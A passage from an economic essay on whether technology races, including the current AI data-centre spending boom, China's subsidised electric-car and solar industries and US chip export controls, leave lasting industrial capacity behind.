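As a way of building industry, the nuclear arms race was extremely expensive. Spending rose and fell for half a century, with no end date after which the engineers could move to other work. The people who paid for the weapons wanted to deter a Soviet attack, and they would say that the absence of a nuclear war was worth any of these sums. That is a serious argument, but it concerns security rather than industry.

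### What remained when the money stopped

OSRD was a temporary agency and closed soon after the war, but the clusters it funded kept growing, including those that later received little federal research money. NASA still operates, and Kantor and Whalley (2023) estimate that it spent slightly more in the capable places, relative to other places, after 1972 than during the race. The contractors' industries kept their gains in those years, but NASA was still a customer, so it is impossible to say how much of the gains would have survived without it.

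By 1988 NASA's contractors had about 29,000 workers, less than a tenth of their peak. No other customer wanted a rocket as large and expensive as the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, and NASA ended its production in 1968, before the first landing.

The same race helped to create integrated circuits, which put several transistors on one chip, but their history was very different. In 1962 the American armed forces and NASA bought nearly all the output, mainly for the Minuteman missile and the Apollo guidance computer, at about $50 each. By 1968 the price had fallen to a little over $2, and the government was buying less than 40 percent of a far larger output. Makers of computers and other civilian equipment bought the rest.

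The government's orders had paid for the early, expensive years in which manufacturers learned to make chips reliably. Civilian customers would probably have come anyway, but later and in smaller numbers at first. As with the data centre in the first section, the race brought progress forward by a few years, but here the industry's later stages depended on how far the early ones had lowered costs.

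The number of firms taking part probably mattered as well. OSRD signed contracts with 461 firms, universities and other organisations, and companies without OSRD contracts produced most of the later growth around them. NASA's ten largest contractors received nearly 70 percent of its contract money in 1965, and universities accounted for less than 2 percent of the jobs. Most of these contractors were large companies with their own suppliers and no reason to teach their neighbours. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central planning prevented people from leaving closed laboratories to start competing firms, so its science cities had skilled people but could not attract or produce new companies until after 1991.

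Radar and the Moon programme also produced different kinds of knowledge. Radar engineers had to work out much of microwave physics as they went, and what they learned applied to television, telephones and computing. The Moon programme's engineers solved harder problems of assembly and reliability, but mostly for one machine.

The wartime programme had civilian buyers waiting, many participants and new, widely useful knowledge, and it also had the advantage of being first. Later programmes had fewer of these advantages, and the most expensive weapons programmes had the fewest civilian buyers. With so few races to compare, nobody can say how much each condition matters on its own.

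## Whether the AI building boom leaves lasting industry

The makers of radar and early microchips relied on military orders before they had civilian customers. AI companies already have civilian customers, which should improve the chance that today's spending creates a lasting industry. However, most of the money buys processors that become outdated within a few years, and foreign plants make nearly all the best ones.

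### Where the money goes

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft do much of the building. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that they spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, and he thinks they are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon spent $51 billion of its $79 billion that quarter on its cloud business and the rest on its other businesses.

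Alphabet told investors that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35 percent went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Microsoft reported that two-thirds of its $41 billion in capital spending from April to June 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), estimates that a modern rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building, wiring and cooling, and that the rack itself accounts for two-thirds of that cost.

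If the whole $720–740 billion followed Alphabet's ratio, roughly $475 billion would go on equipment with a six-year life and $255 billion on longer-lived assets. The short-lived share may be growing. At Microsoft it was only about half in autumn 2025, according to the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). Higher component prices explain some of the increase. An accounting change Microsoft made in July 2026 also removes many future data-centre leases from its capital spending, so its reported share of short-lived assets could rise further without any change in what it builds.

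These accounts leave out some of the most durable assets because other companies own them. Electricity companies build most of the power plants and grid links. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, allowing its owner, Constellation, to restart it. The reactor could outlast several generations of the chips it powers.

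### What is left after ten years

Suppose a company spends $65 billion on servers and $35 billion on buildings for its data centres, and each asset loses value evenly over its life. After ten years, servers that last six years are worth nothing, and buildings that last 25 years keep 60 percent of their value, or 0.6 × $35 billion = $21 billion. The table shows how the remaining value changes with the split and with the life of the buildings.

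| Spent on servers, out of $100 billion | Left if buildings last 15 years | Left if they last 25 years | Left if they last 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $17 billion | $30 billion | $38 billion |
| $65 billion | $12 billion | $21 billion | $26 billion |
| $80 billion | $7 billion | $12 billion | $15 billion |

Had the company spent everything on assets with a 40-year life, it would have $75 billion left.

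The assumed life of the buildings matters almost as much as the split. Microsoft raised its estimate from 15 to 25 years in July 2026, citing its operating history. In the middle row, that change alone adds $9 billion. The true value depends on whether anyone still wants to fill the buildings with new servers. A site with a large grid connection might sell for more than the table shows, because a new connection can take years to get. An empty hall in a remote place might sell for very little.

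To keep the data centres running for the full ten years, the company would have to replace the servers after six. If the new ones cost another $65 billion, it will have spent $165 billion by year ten and will have assets worth about $43 billion, half of that in four-year-old servers. The spending is therefore more like a recurring expense than a one-time investment in lasting infrastructure.

An owner can accept a rack's short life if it earns its price back quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues found that cloud companies charged $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent the $4.5 million rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. A rack in constant use would pay for itself in about a year. Even at half the lowest price and rented only half the time, it would take in $1.65 million a year and pay for itself in just over three years. The estimate uses published prices, but large customers negotiate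 lower ones, and rents fall when better chips arrive.

Free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell at the four companies from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count. Fast growth would cause some of this drop even if every rack paid off, because each company pays for next year's racks with the rent from this year's smaller number. But the figures do not yet confirm a one-year payback. Even if the investors do well, the third premise is about the plant and skills that remain in the country, and a rack provides neither once it is scrap, however profitable it was.

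### Railways and fibre

British investors went through a much larger boom, relative to the economy, in the 1840s. Parliament authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, though companies never built some of them. Investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, nearly as much as the national government's total spending. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, compares this to spending more than $1 trillion, or about 7 percent of output, in the United States when he wrote. The four American companies plan to spend a little over 2 percent of American output in 2026.

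Almost all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her shares in one northern line, issued at £50, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20. Building continued during the collapse because companies that had already spent so much would rather finish the lines and earn a little than abandon them. Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied several technology bubbles, argues that investors could have seen from available figures that there would be too little traffic.

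Yet in another study Odlyzko describes the result as a "nationwide communication network of great utility". Many of the lines are still in use, including the Great Northern Railway, which Parliament authorised in 1846 and which is now part of the main line from London to Scotland. Investors in the 1830s boom eventually did well after prices collapsed, and their success encouraged the investors who then lost money in the 1840s.

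The railway boom produced useful lines, but it was not necessarily a good way to build them. In *The World's First Railway System* (2009), the economist Mark Casson worked out a planned network that would have served Britain about as well by 1914 with roughly 13,000 miles of line instead of 20,000. Competing companies had built parallel routes, and Parliament had failed to coordinate them. Britain also did not need a foreign rival to get its railways, since investors funded them for private profit.

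American fibre-optic cable followed a similar course in the late 1990s, on a much smaller scale. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks in the order of $100 billion. Companies laid cable believing that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, but it was doubling closer to once a year. Better equipment also let each fibre carry many more signals, so the country needed fewer fibres. Shareholders and lenders lost heavily when two of the largest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. New owners bought networks cheaply, and much of the cable is still in use more than 25 years later. Owners can carry more traffic on it by replacing only the equipment at each end.

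### The case for useful bubbles

The economist Carlota Perez turned this pattern into a theory in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including those of railways, electricity and steel, and cars and oil. In each, financiers first rushed into the new technology and built far more than a cautious calculation would have justified. A crash followed, and the infrastructure then served a long period of wider prosperity. In her account, that prosperity also depends on governments restraining finance and creating conditions in which industry can use what the speculators built. Perez has since described AI as a stage in the information revolution that began in the 1970s, so the present boom may not be the early rush in her theory.

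Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber make a bolder case in *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation* (2024). Large new systems need many investments at once. Nobody wants to build a power plant for data centres that may not come, a data centre without a power plant, or software for either. When everyone shares an exaggerated confidence in the future, they build together, and some of what they expected comes true as a result. Hobart and Huber include state projects such as the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, where a shared belief in the mission played the same part. Kantor and Whalley measured modest economic effects from the Moon landing, which suggests that such enthusiasm can achieve its goal and still leave little industry.

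A weakness in both books is that they mostly study bubbles that left something valuable. People remember the railway boom partly because the railways are still in use. The economist Paul Krugman says the fall in railway spending pushed Britain into a nasty recession, so the bust also hurt people who had never owned a share.

The argument that bubbles can leave useful infrastructure behind applies less well to AI than it did to railways or fibre. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a comparison of several technology booms, accepts that infrastructure can be worth having even when its investors overpay, and that data centres risk overcapacity as fibre did. But the cable left by bankrupt fibre companies needed only new equipment at each end, while reusing the building and grid link left by a bankrupt data-centre company would take most of the original investment again.

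A crash would still make computing cheap for a while. Start-ups and universities could rent chips they cannot afford now, and Carpinelli and colleagues point out that owners can move older chips to easier tasks. But people might not find new uses in time. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, several years after the telecoms crash, and both had plenty of fibre to use. If AI investment collapsed in 2028, chips bought in 2026 would reach the end of their expected life in 2032. A use that took five years to develop would arrive in 2033, after most of those chips had been retired.

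The spending could also leave better cooling, more efficient chip designs and people who know how to run very large computer systems. These could be more valuable than the buildings, and the table above does not include them. The wartime research clusters kept growing mainly because new firms moved in, and the same could happen around a chip plant. It is less likely around a data centre, which employs few people once it is running and can serve customers anywhere.

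### What other users give up

The boom's net contribution depends on what the electricity, materials and people would otherwise have produced. Its contribution to growth also looks smaller once imports are subtracted. The economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of the increase in American demand in the first half of 2025 to computing equipment and software. After subtracting imports, Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment accounted for about 20 percent of economic growth in the first nine months of the year. Much of the equipment came from abroad, with many of the servers arriving from Mexico and Vietnam. Carpinelli and colleagues note that official statistics may miss part of the profit that American chip designers make on this foreign production.

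Memory chips are the clearest case of AI buyers outbidding others. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which takes up far more of a factory's silicon than the same amount of ordinary memory. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory. In December 2025 the American maker Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger and faster-growing customers. Microsoft expected revenue from Windows licences and devices to fall by a high-teens percentage in the year to June 2027, partly because more expensive components were raising computer prices. It also cited high inventories and a comparison with an unusually good year, so the forecast decline cannot be attributed to AI alone.

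Data centres also compete for electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that they used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. In July 2024, the price of guaranteed generating capacity rose from about $29 to about $270 per megawatt per day at the auction held by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states. PJM's independent market monitor named data centres, including some not yet built, as the main cause. Homes and factories in the region pay for this capacity too, so the local opposition described earlier has some basis. High prices should encourage companies to build power plants, but that takes years, and customers pay more in the meantime.

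Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of new American AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Universities lose people who would have taught the next generation and worked on problems with no immediate customer. Some of that loss is temporary, since engineers who leave the large laboratories often start or join smaller firms and take their skills with them.

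Until recently, the large companies paid for the building out of their profits and needed to borrow little. They now raise more of the money from investors. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter came to 121 percent of the cash from its operations, and it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). In the first nine months of 2026, five companies (the usual four and Oracle) sold $218 billion of bonds (LaC News24, 2026, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*). Other borrowers may have to pay more as a result, though these bond sales do not show how much more.

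Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September, so it could not quickly stop building if customers lost interest. Investors have begun to worry, and Alphabet's shares lost nearly $500 billion in value in one day in October, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

### Electricity in the United States and China

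China is building far more power generation, the most durable kind of infrastructure, than the United States. Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of capacity, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, Dan Wang writes in The Freedom Frequency. He counts 39 nuclear plants under construction in China and none in the United States.

The tenfold gap exaggerates the difference in electricity, because capacity is the most a plant can produce at one moment. Much of the Chinese total is solar, and solar farms in China average only about 15 percent of their capacity over a year. Even if all the Chinese additions performed as poorly as solar and all the American ones ran at full capacity day and night, China would still have added an average of 300 gigawatts of output and the United States 200. The real gap is much larger, because many of the American additions are solar and wind as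 well.

China built most of this to supply factories, cities and electric cars and to import less fuel, not for AI. Its data centres now benefit from plants that would have existed without an AI race. In the United States, a shortage of electricity has held AI companies back. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October 2025 that for several years the company had been short of space or power to install chips, not of chips, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. This gives American companies a reason to pay for new power plants and grid links, which could be the most useful thing the boom leaves behind.

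Wang used to think China's ability to build would decide the contest in its favour. He now puts more weight on its shortage of advanced chips, a gap he says is still widening.

### Chip plants in Taiwan and Arizona

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but they depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. TSMC produces over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, and nearly all of its newest ones come from Taiwan, according to a CNBC report summarised in UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд* (2026). TSMC in turn needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. In December 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told an audience that included the heads of several American chip companies, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you". (Wafers are the silicon discs on which a factory prints chips.)

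Wei was speaking in Phoenix, Arizona, where TSMC was breaking ground for a fifth plant. Its American plans have grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, which would pay for ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre. So far one plant is in production:

| Arizona plant | Generation of chip | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4-nanometre | Volume production since late 2024 |
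| Second | 3-nanometre | Installing machines; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2-nanometre and its successor | Under construction; production due by 2030 |
| Fifth | Not stated | Ground broken |

TSMC's first Arizona plant has done better than many people expected. TSMC had postponed its opening because there were too few skilled workers to install the machines, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. By July 2026 the plant was contributing to profits, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) reports that the chip company AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors made there, and that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026. Apple sells over 200 million iPhones a year, each with several chips, so Arizona still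 supplies a small part of its needs.

For AI, the plant's most important achievement came in October 2025, when it began making wafers for Blackwell, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. Marquez (2025), in *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*, describes production as ramping up. The finished wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Nvidia designed Blackwell's successor, Rubin, for the 3-nanometre process. TSMC's second Arizona plant will not offer that process until 2027, nearly five years after production began in Taiwan in late 2022. Taiwan's government wants the newest process to stay on the island. Intel also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but so far mainly for its own processors.

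These plants still come closest to fitting the third premise. Chip makers often keep a plant running for decades by moving it to simpler products when it is no longer advanced. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), and expects to employ 6,000 when the first three plants are complete. The White House projects 10,000 direct jobs from the wider expansion. It also cites more than 12,000 construction jobs, but these will last only as long as the building work.

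It is unclear how much of this the United States owes to its rivalry with China. Under the CHIPS Act, which Congress passed largely because of that rivalry, the Biden administration awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. The grants were about a tenth of the $65 billion that TSMC then planned to invest. TSMC attributes its expansion since then to strong demand from American customers, but President Trump has also pressed Taiwan to move production. Local subsidies are harder to count as a national gain. TSMC has told Texas officials that a property tax cut would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion plant there, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). If TSMC would otherwise build the plant in Arizona, the tax cut would change the plant's location without adding to what the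 country can make.

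## China's electric cars, solar panels and chips under intense competition

Public and private money poured into China's electric-car and solar industries, far too many plants opened, and prices fell below cost. American data-centre builders may later face the same problem. Both Chinese industries are now the largest of their kind in the world, which makes them the strongest recent evidence for the third premise, that rivalry leaves lasting industry behind. But the rivals were mainly Chinese cities and companies, so they are better evidence about domestic competition than about a race between states.

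### How cities compete for factories

Chinese cities can offer manufacturers cheap land, tax refunds, loans from local banks and capital from state-backed funds. The tax system rewards them for doing so, because local governments keep half of the value-added tax and companies pay it largely where they produce. A city with a car plant therefore earns revenue on cars sold in other provinces, while a city without one earns little when its own residents buy cars.

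Officials' careers may push them the same way. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders with faster-growing economies had a better chance of promotion. In 2012, Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found instead that growth did little for an official's rank in the Communist Party's Central Committee and that connections to top leaders counted for more. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan later found that economic results matter more for promotion at lower levels of government. Those levels do much of the recruiting of factories, so the incentive probably still shapes industry even if it is weaker higher up.

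Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, is the best-known success among the cities that backed electric-car makers. In 2020 investors linked to the city put 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, into NIO, which was short of cash. NIO recovered and based its Chinese business in Hefei. Nanjing backed Byton, which ran out of money before mass-producing a car.

A subsidized plant can benefit its city while leaving the country worse off. Suppose a plant brings a city 10 billion yuan in taxes, wages and orders and costs it 6 billion in land and subsidies, for a net gain of 4 billion. If 7 billion of the 10 comes from sales that plants elsewhere lose, the country gains 3 billion for its 6 billion and is 3 billion worse off. If suppliers and engineers also learn things from the plant that are worth 5 billion to companies in other cities, the country comes out 2 billion ahead. When an industry is young,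 there is much to learn and there are few plants to take sales from. Later there is less to learn and more sales come at other plants' expense, but the city still gains 4 billion, so it has no reason to stop subsidizing plants.

### What the competition built

Solar power shows how deep the resulting industry can be. CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes local governments handing out land, tax breaks and finance after China set its climate targets in 2020. The country's share of world production in 2024 was:

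| Stage of production | China's share |
|---|---|
| Polysilicon, the purified raw material | 93.2% |
| Wafers | 96.6% |
| Cells | 92.3% |
| Finished modules | 86.4% |

Solar technology also improved. China's share of the world's solar patent applications rose from 13 percent in 2004 to about 65 percent in 2024, though this somewhat overstates its progress because officials have long rewarded filing. The efficiency of mass-produced cells rose from 21.8 percent in 2018 to 25.4 percent in 2024, and TOPCon, a more efficient type of cell, grew from 8 to 70 percent of the market in three years.

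Electric cars followed a similar course. By Bloomberg's count, China had around 500 registered makers in 2019 and about 100 in 2023. The country now builds more than 70 percent of the world's electric cars, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), and two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, make over half of the batteries. Fortune (2026) reports that BYD has passed Tesla as the largest electric-car maker. China also has 97 percent of production capacity for anode materials, which form one of a battery's two electrodes, according to an IEA figure cited by pv magazine (2026).

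This is the outcome expected under the third premise, but part of it would have happened without the subsidies. China already had cheap engineering labour and a large electronics industry, and Germany's solar subsidies had created a market for its panels. Scott Kennedy of CSIS put government support for electric cars at over $230 billion between 2009 and 2023, including tax exemptions for buyers. That sum has to be subtracted from whatever the industry is worth to China. Foreign buyers also got part of the benefit, because they paid less for panels and cars that Chinese taxpayers had helped to finance.

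### Involution and its costs

Chinese officials call the current state of these industries "involution" (*neijuan*), a word students and office workers popularized for exhausting competition in which nobody gets ahead. CSIS notes that the term also lets the government avoid the more sensitive word "overcapacity".

In 2024, the world's factories could make more than twice as many solar modules as were installed worldwide. Module prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25 percent in 2024. The five largest Chinese makers cut their workforce by over 30 percent in 2024, and more than 40 smaller firms went bankrupt, were bought or left the industry.

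Carmakers have fared better, though not well. The consultancy AlixPartners counted 129 brands selling electric and plug-in hybrid cars in China in 2024, and expected only 15 to be financially viable by 2030. Business Today's *China's auto industry profit margin crashes from 9% to 3.6%* (2026) puts the industry's annual capacity near 63 million vehicles. Chinese carmakers sold 26.3 million vehicles, including exports, in the first ten months of 2026, according to Il Messaggero's *Cina, mercato auto interno previsto sotto i 19 milioni nel 2026* (2026). At that pace, they would use about half their capacity over the full year.

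Suppliers have paid for part of the price war. Carmakers took about 170 days on average to pay them, in effect borrowing interest-free from companies with less access to credit. This weakens the industrial base that competition is supposed to build, because suppliers that wait nearly half a year for payment have less to spend on improving their parts.

Caixin (2025) describes articles in the Party journal *Qiushi* that blame involution for stagnating innovation as well as waste. Evidence from solar so far suggests that innovation continued, since TOPCon cells took over the market while prices were collapsing. But companies were using research from more profitable years, and the effect of large job cuts on new designs may take time to appear.

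### The campaign of 2025 and 2026

The Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, first called for preventing "involution", or excessive competition, in July 2024, and the campaign later spread from steel and cement to solar, electric cars and internet platforms, according to Caixin's *What Beijing Is Learning From Its War on ‘Excessive Competition’* (2025). In mid-2025, President Xi Jinping publicly questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Large carmakers promised to pay suppliers within 60 days.

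Polysilicon makers went furthest in limiting competition, cutting output by 29.6 percent in the first ten months of 2025. Prices rose by 38.9 percent by November, according to China Policy's *uneven recovery marks China’s PV industry 'anti-involution' progress*. The leading producers also set up a joint company with 3 billion yuan of capital, under a plan to buy and close about a third of the industry's capacity. Antitrust lawyers in most countries would describe an agreement among producers to cut output and raise prices as a cartel.

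Early results for cars also looked good, with major carmakers' gross margins rising in the third quarter of 2025, Caixin (2026) reports. But by January 2026 a new round of price cuts had begun, and regulators summoned the companies again. In April four ministries warned makers of electric cars and batteries, and told local governments to stop the subsidies driving factory construction, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

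| Measure | Earlier | Later | What else affected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit margin of the car industry | 4.3% in 2024 | 3.2% in January–October 2026 | Dearer memory chips and lithium, weak demand at home |
| Net losses of major solar manufacturers | About $4.4 billion in 2024 | Almost $5.5 billion in 2025 | Capacity built before the campaign |
| Gross margin of the module maker Jinko | 7.3% in the third quarter of 2025 | 12.3% in the third quarter of 2026 | More sales of its pricier modules |
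| Producer prices, against a year earlier | Down 3.6% in July 2025 | Up 5.7% in October 2026 | Energy costs since the start of the Iran war |

The rise in China's producer prices after more than three years of decline is the figure most likely to mislead, because the campaign may not be its main cause. Capital Economics, a research firm quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *China's producer prices top forecasts in October*, attributes the rise mainly to energy and AI-related electronics and expects prices to fall again next year. The campaign may still have had some effect, since the decline had already narrowed to 1.4 percent in January 2026, before the war, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Producer Price Indexes in January 2026* (2026).

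The car figures may make the campaign look worse than it was. Cui Dongshu, who heads the Chinese passenger-car association, calculated that cost per car rose by 6.8 percent in the ten months and revenue per car by 5.6 percent, according to 世界新聞網's *賣車難賺 中國汽車業利潤率掉到1.9%*. Price cuts alone therefore cannot explain the fall in margins. Domestic sales of passenger cars also dropped by 22.3 percent. Li Wei, an economist at the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing, argues in CKGSB Knowledge's *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China’s Domestic Demand Problem* (2026) that weak demand at home is the deeper problem. If he is right, officials who restrain price cuts are not addressing the underlying cause.

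Solar shows a partial recovery. pv magazine's *Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA* (2026) reports that module prices were 10 to 30 percent above their 2025 level, though still too low to restore profits. Jinko Holdings (2026) had almost stopped losing money by the third quarter. Yet 魏 (2026), in *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*, counted 19 loss-makers among 22 companies in the main supply chain, with combined net losses of 31.4 billion yuan in nine months. Daqo New Energy (2026) sold polysilicon at an average of $4.12 a kilogram in the third quarter, below its production cost of $4.23 in cash and $5.37 with depreciation. Selling below cost is illegal in China, and the third quarter was more than a year into the campaign.

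The consultancy Trivium China says the campaign as a whole "hasn't worked". Its *Beijing's Involution Toolkit* explains that regulators are now turning from prices to the practices that let firms keep them low. New accounting standards make it harder to hide discounts and warranty costs, and the finance ministry will cut the tax rebate on exported electric vehicles from 13 to 9 percent in April 2027. These measures don't change what a city earns from a new plant. Beijing still sets growth targets while it cracks down on over-investment, and China Leadership Monitor blames this contradiction for the campaign's difficulties.

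### How much rivalry is too much

Chinese carmakers' low profit margins are a rough warning that competition may now be too intense for innovation. In the British data behind the inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation, patenting peaked when profits were about 5 percent of sales, and Chinese carmakers now earn less than that. But the study measured profit differently, and its peak may not apply to China's car industry.

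A shake-out strengthens an industry only if the weak firms close. China's solar industry had an earlier glut, which ended in 2012 and 2013 when Europe cut its subsidies and foreign governments imposed duties. Hundreds of firms stopped operating, including the giants Suntech and LDK. CSIS credits that crisis with producing the consolidated industry that went on to dominate the world, and expects the present crisis to do the same. This is plausible for the strongest companies, but a city that has put public money into a weak firm has a strong reason to keep it open.

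Japanese officials tried to avoid the shake-out by choosing the carmakers in advance. In 1961 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was preparing to open the economy to imports, and feared that American companies would crush Japan's many small producers. It planned to sort the Japanese producers into groups with separate products and to keep newcomers out. Honda then made only motorcycles, so its founder, Soichiro Honda, fought the plan and hurried a small truck and a sports car onto the market in 1963 to make the company a carmaker before the plan could become law. The Diet never passed the bill. In 1982 Honda became the first Japanese company to build cars in the United States.

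One success is weak evidence, since the newcomers that failed are easily overlooked. In 2001, Mariko Sakakibara and Michael Porter looked at Japanese industries more broadly and found that those with more active rivalry at home, measured by how much market shares moved, tended to have larger shares of world exports. Japan restricted car imports until 1965, so its carmakers competed with one another while protected from foreign rivals, much as Chinese firms did in their early years.

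Honda also paid for its move into cars with its motorcycle profits. If the cars had failed, Honda would have borne the loss, whereas much of the loss on a failed Chinese carmaker falls on the city that backed it. A government that caps the number of firms, as MITI wanted to, may shut out one that would have succeeded as Honda did. If it instead stops cities from covering losses, it can let any firm enter and let competition determine how many survive.

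### Whether AI developers show the same pattern

Chinese AI companies have also had a price war. In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced a model more than 99 percent below what it said was the industry norm. Within days Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97 percent and Baidu made two models free. By the end of that year the authorities had registered 302 generative AI services. The developer Zhipu lost nearly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of about 312 million. Before the Lunar New Year of 2026, Alibaba and Tencent promised users billions of yuan in gifts to attract them to their chatbots. In February the market regulator summoned both, along with other platform companies, and told them to rein in promotions that feed price wars, according to Newsit's *Η Κίνα καλεί την Alibaba και άλλες πλατφόρμες* (2026). The order covered platforms in general, not AI models specifically.

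American laboratories lose money too, so losses alone don't prove involution. Cars and solar stood out because city governments kept failing companies alive, which is less common among model developers. ByteDance and Alibaba fund their models from other businesses, and a hedge fund founded by DeepSeek's chief executive financed his laboratory. The start-up 01.AI stopped training the largest models in early 2025 because it judged that it could not keep up. But Zhipu raised money that year from investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, which looks more like the car industry.

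The familiar pattern of overbuilding is clearest in data centres. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that Chinese governments and companies had announced more than 500 projects in two years. It cited Chinese reports that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity stood idle. Many of the centres had the wrong chips or were too far from customers. Meanwhile, Chinese laboratories were short of good chips.

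### Competition by denial

The United States is partly responsible for China's shortage of good chips. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, and has since loosened some of them. If pressure builds industry, these controls may be strengthening the rival they are meant to hold back.

Several facts fit that worry. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made using a 7-nanometre process, which the controls were supposed to prevent. Huawei's Ascend processors are now the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. In 2025 Huawei offered a system that joins 384 of them. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it had 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's best rack of 72 chips and used about four times the electricity. High electricity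 use is less of a handicap in China than elsewhere.

The controls also changed how Chinese engineers wrote software. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits by slowing the links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers reorganised the model's work so that the chips exchanged less data. The controls gave them the motive that Corrigan described, though they might have looked for such savings anyway, because efficiency saves any developer money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that the controls also held the company back.

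The evidence on the other side begins with manufacturing. SMIC cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses, which only ASML makes. It instead prints the finest layers in several passes with older machines, and each pass can introduce faults. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2025 that Huawei had doubled its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, to around 40 percent. If a wafer costs $10,000 and has room for 60 chips, a 40 percent yield produces 24 working chips at $417 each, while a 70 percent yield produces 42 at $238 each.

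Outside estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei makes differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Kessler had a reason to make the controls look effective. But the higher estimate doesn't prove that China is self-reliant, because many of those chips contained South Korean memory and parts that TSMC had made before it discovered they were going to Huawei.

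Chinese laboratories still want foreign chips enough to break the law to get them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Wang writes in The Freedom Frequency that laboratories are scrambling to rent or smuggle the chips they need, and expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. China also lags in making chipmaking tools. ASML is barred from selling its best machines in China, but it still earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue there because Chinese chip makers bought all the older equipment they could get. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet made a working chip.

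### What would have happened without the controls

China's drive to make its own chips began long before 2022. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, issued in 2015, aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in key components. Cities also backed chip projects, with some of the same waste as in the car industry. A project in Wuhan that promised to invest 128 billion yuan collapsed without making a chip.

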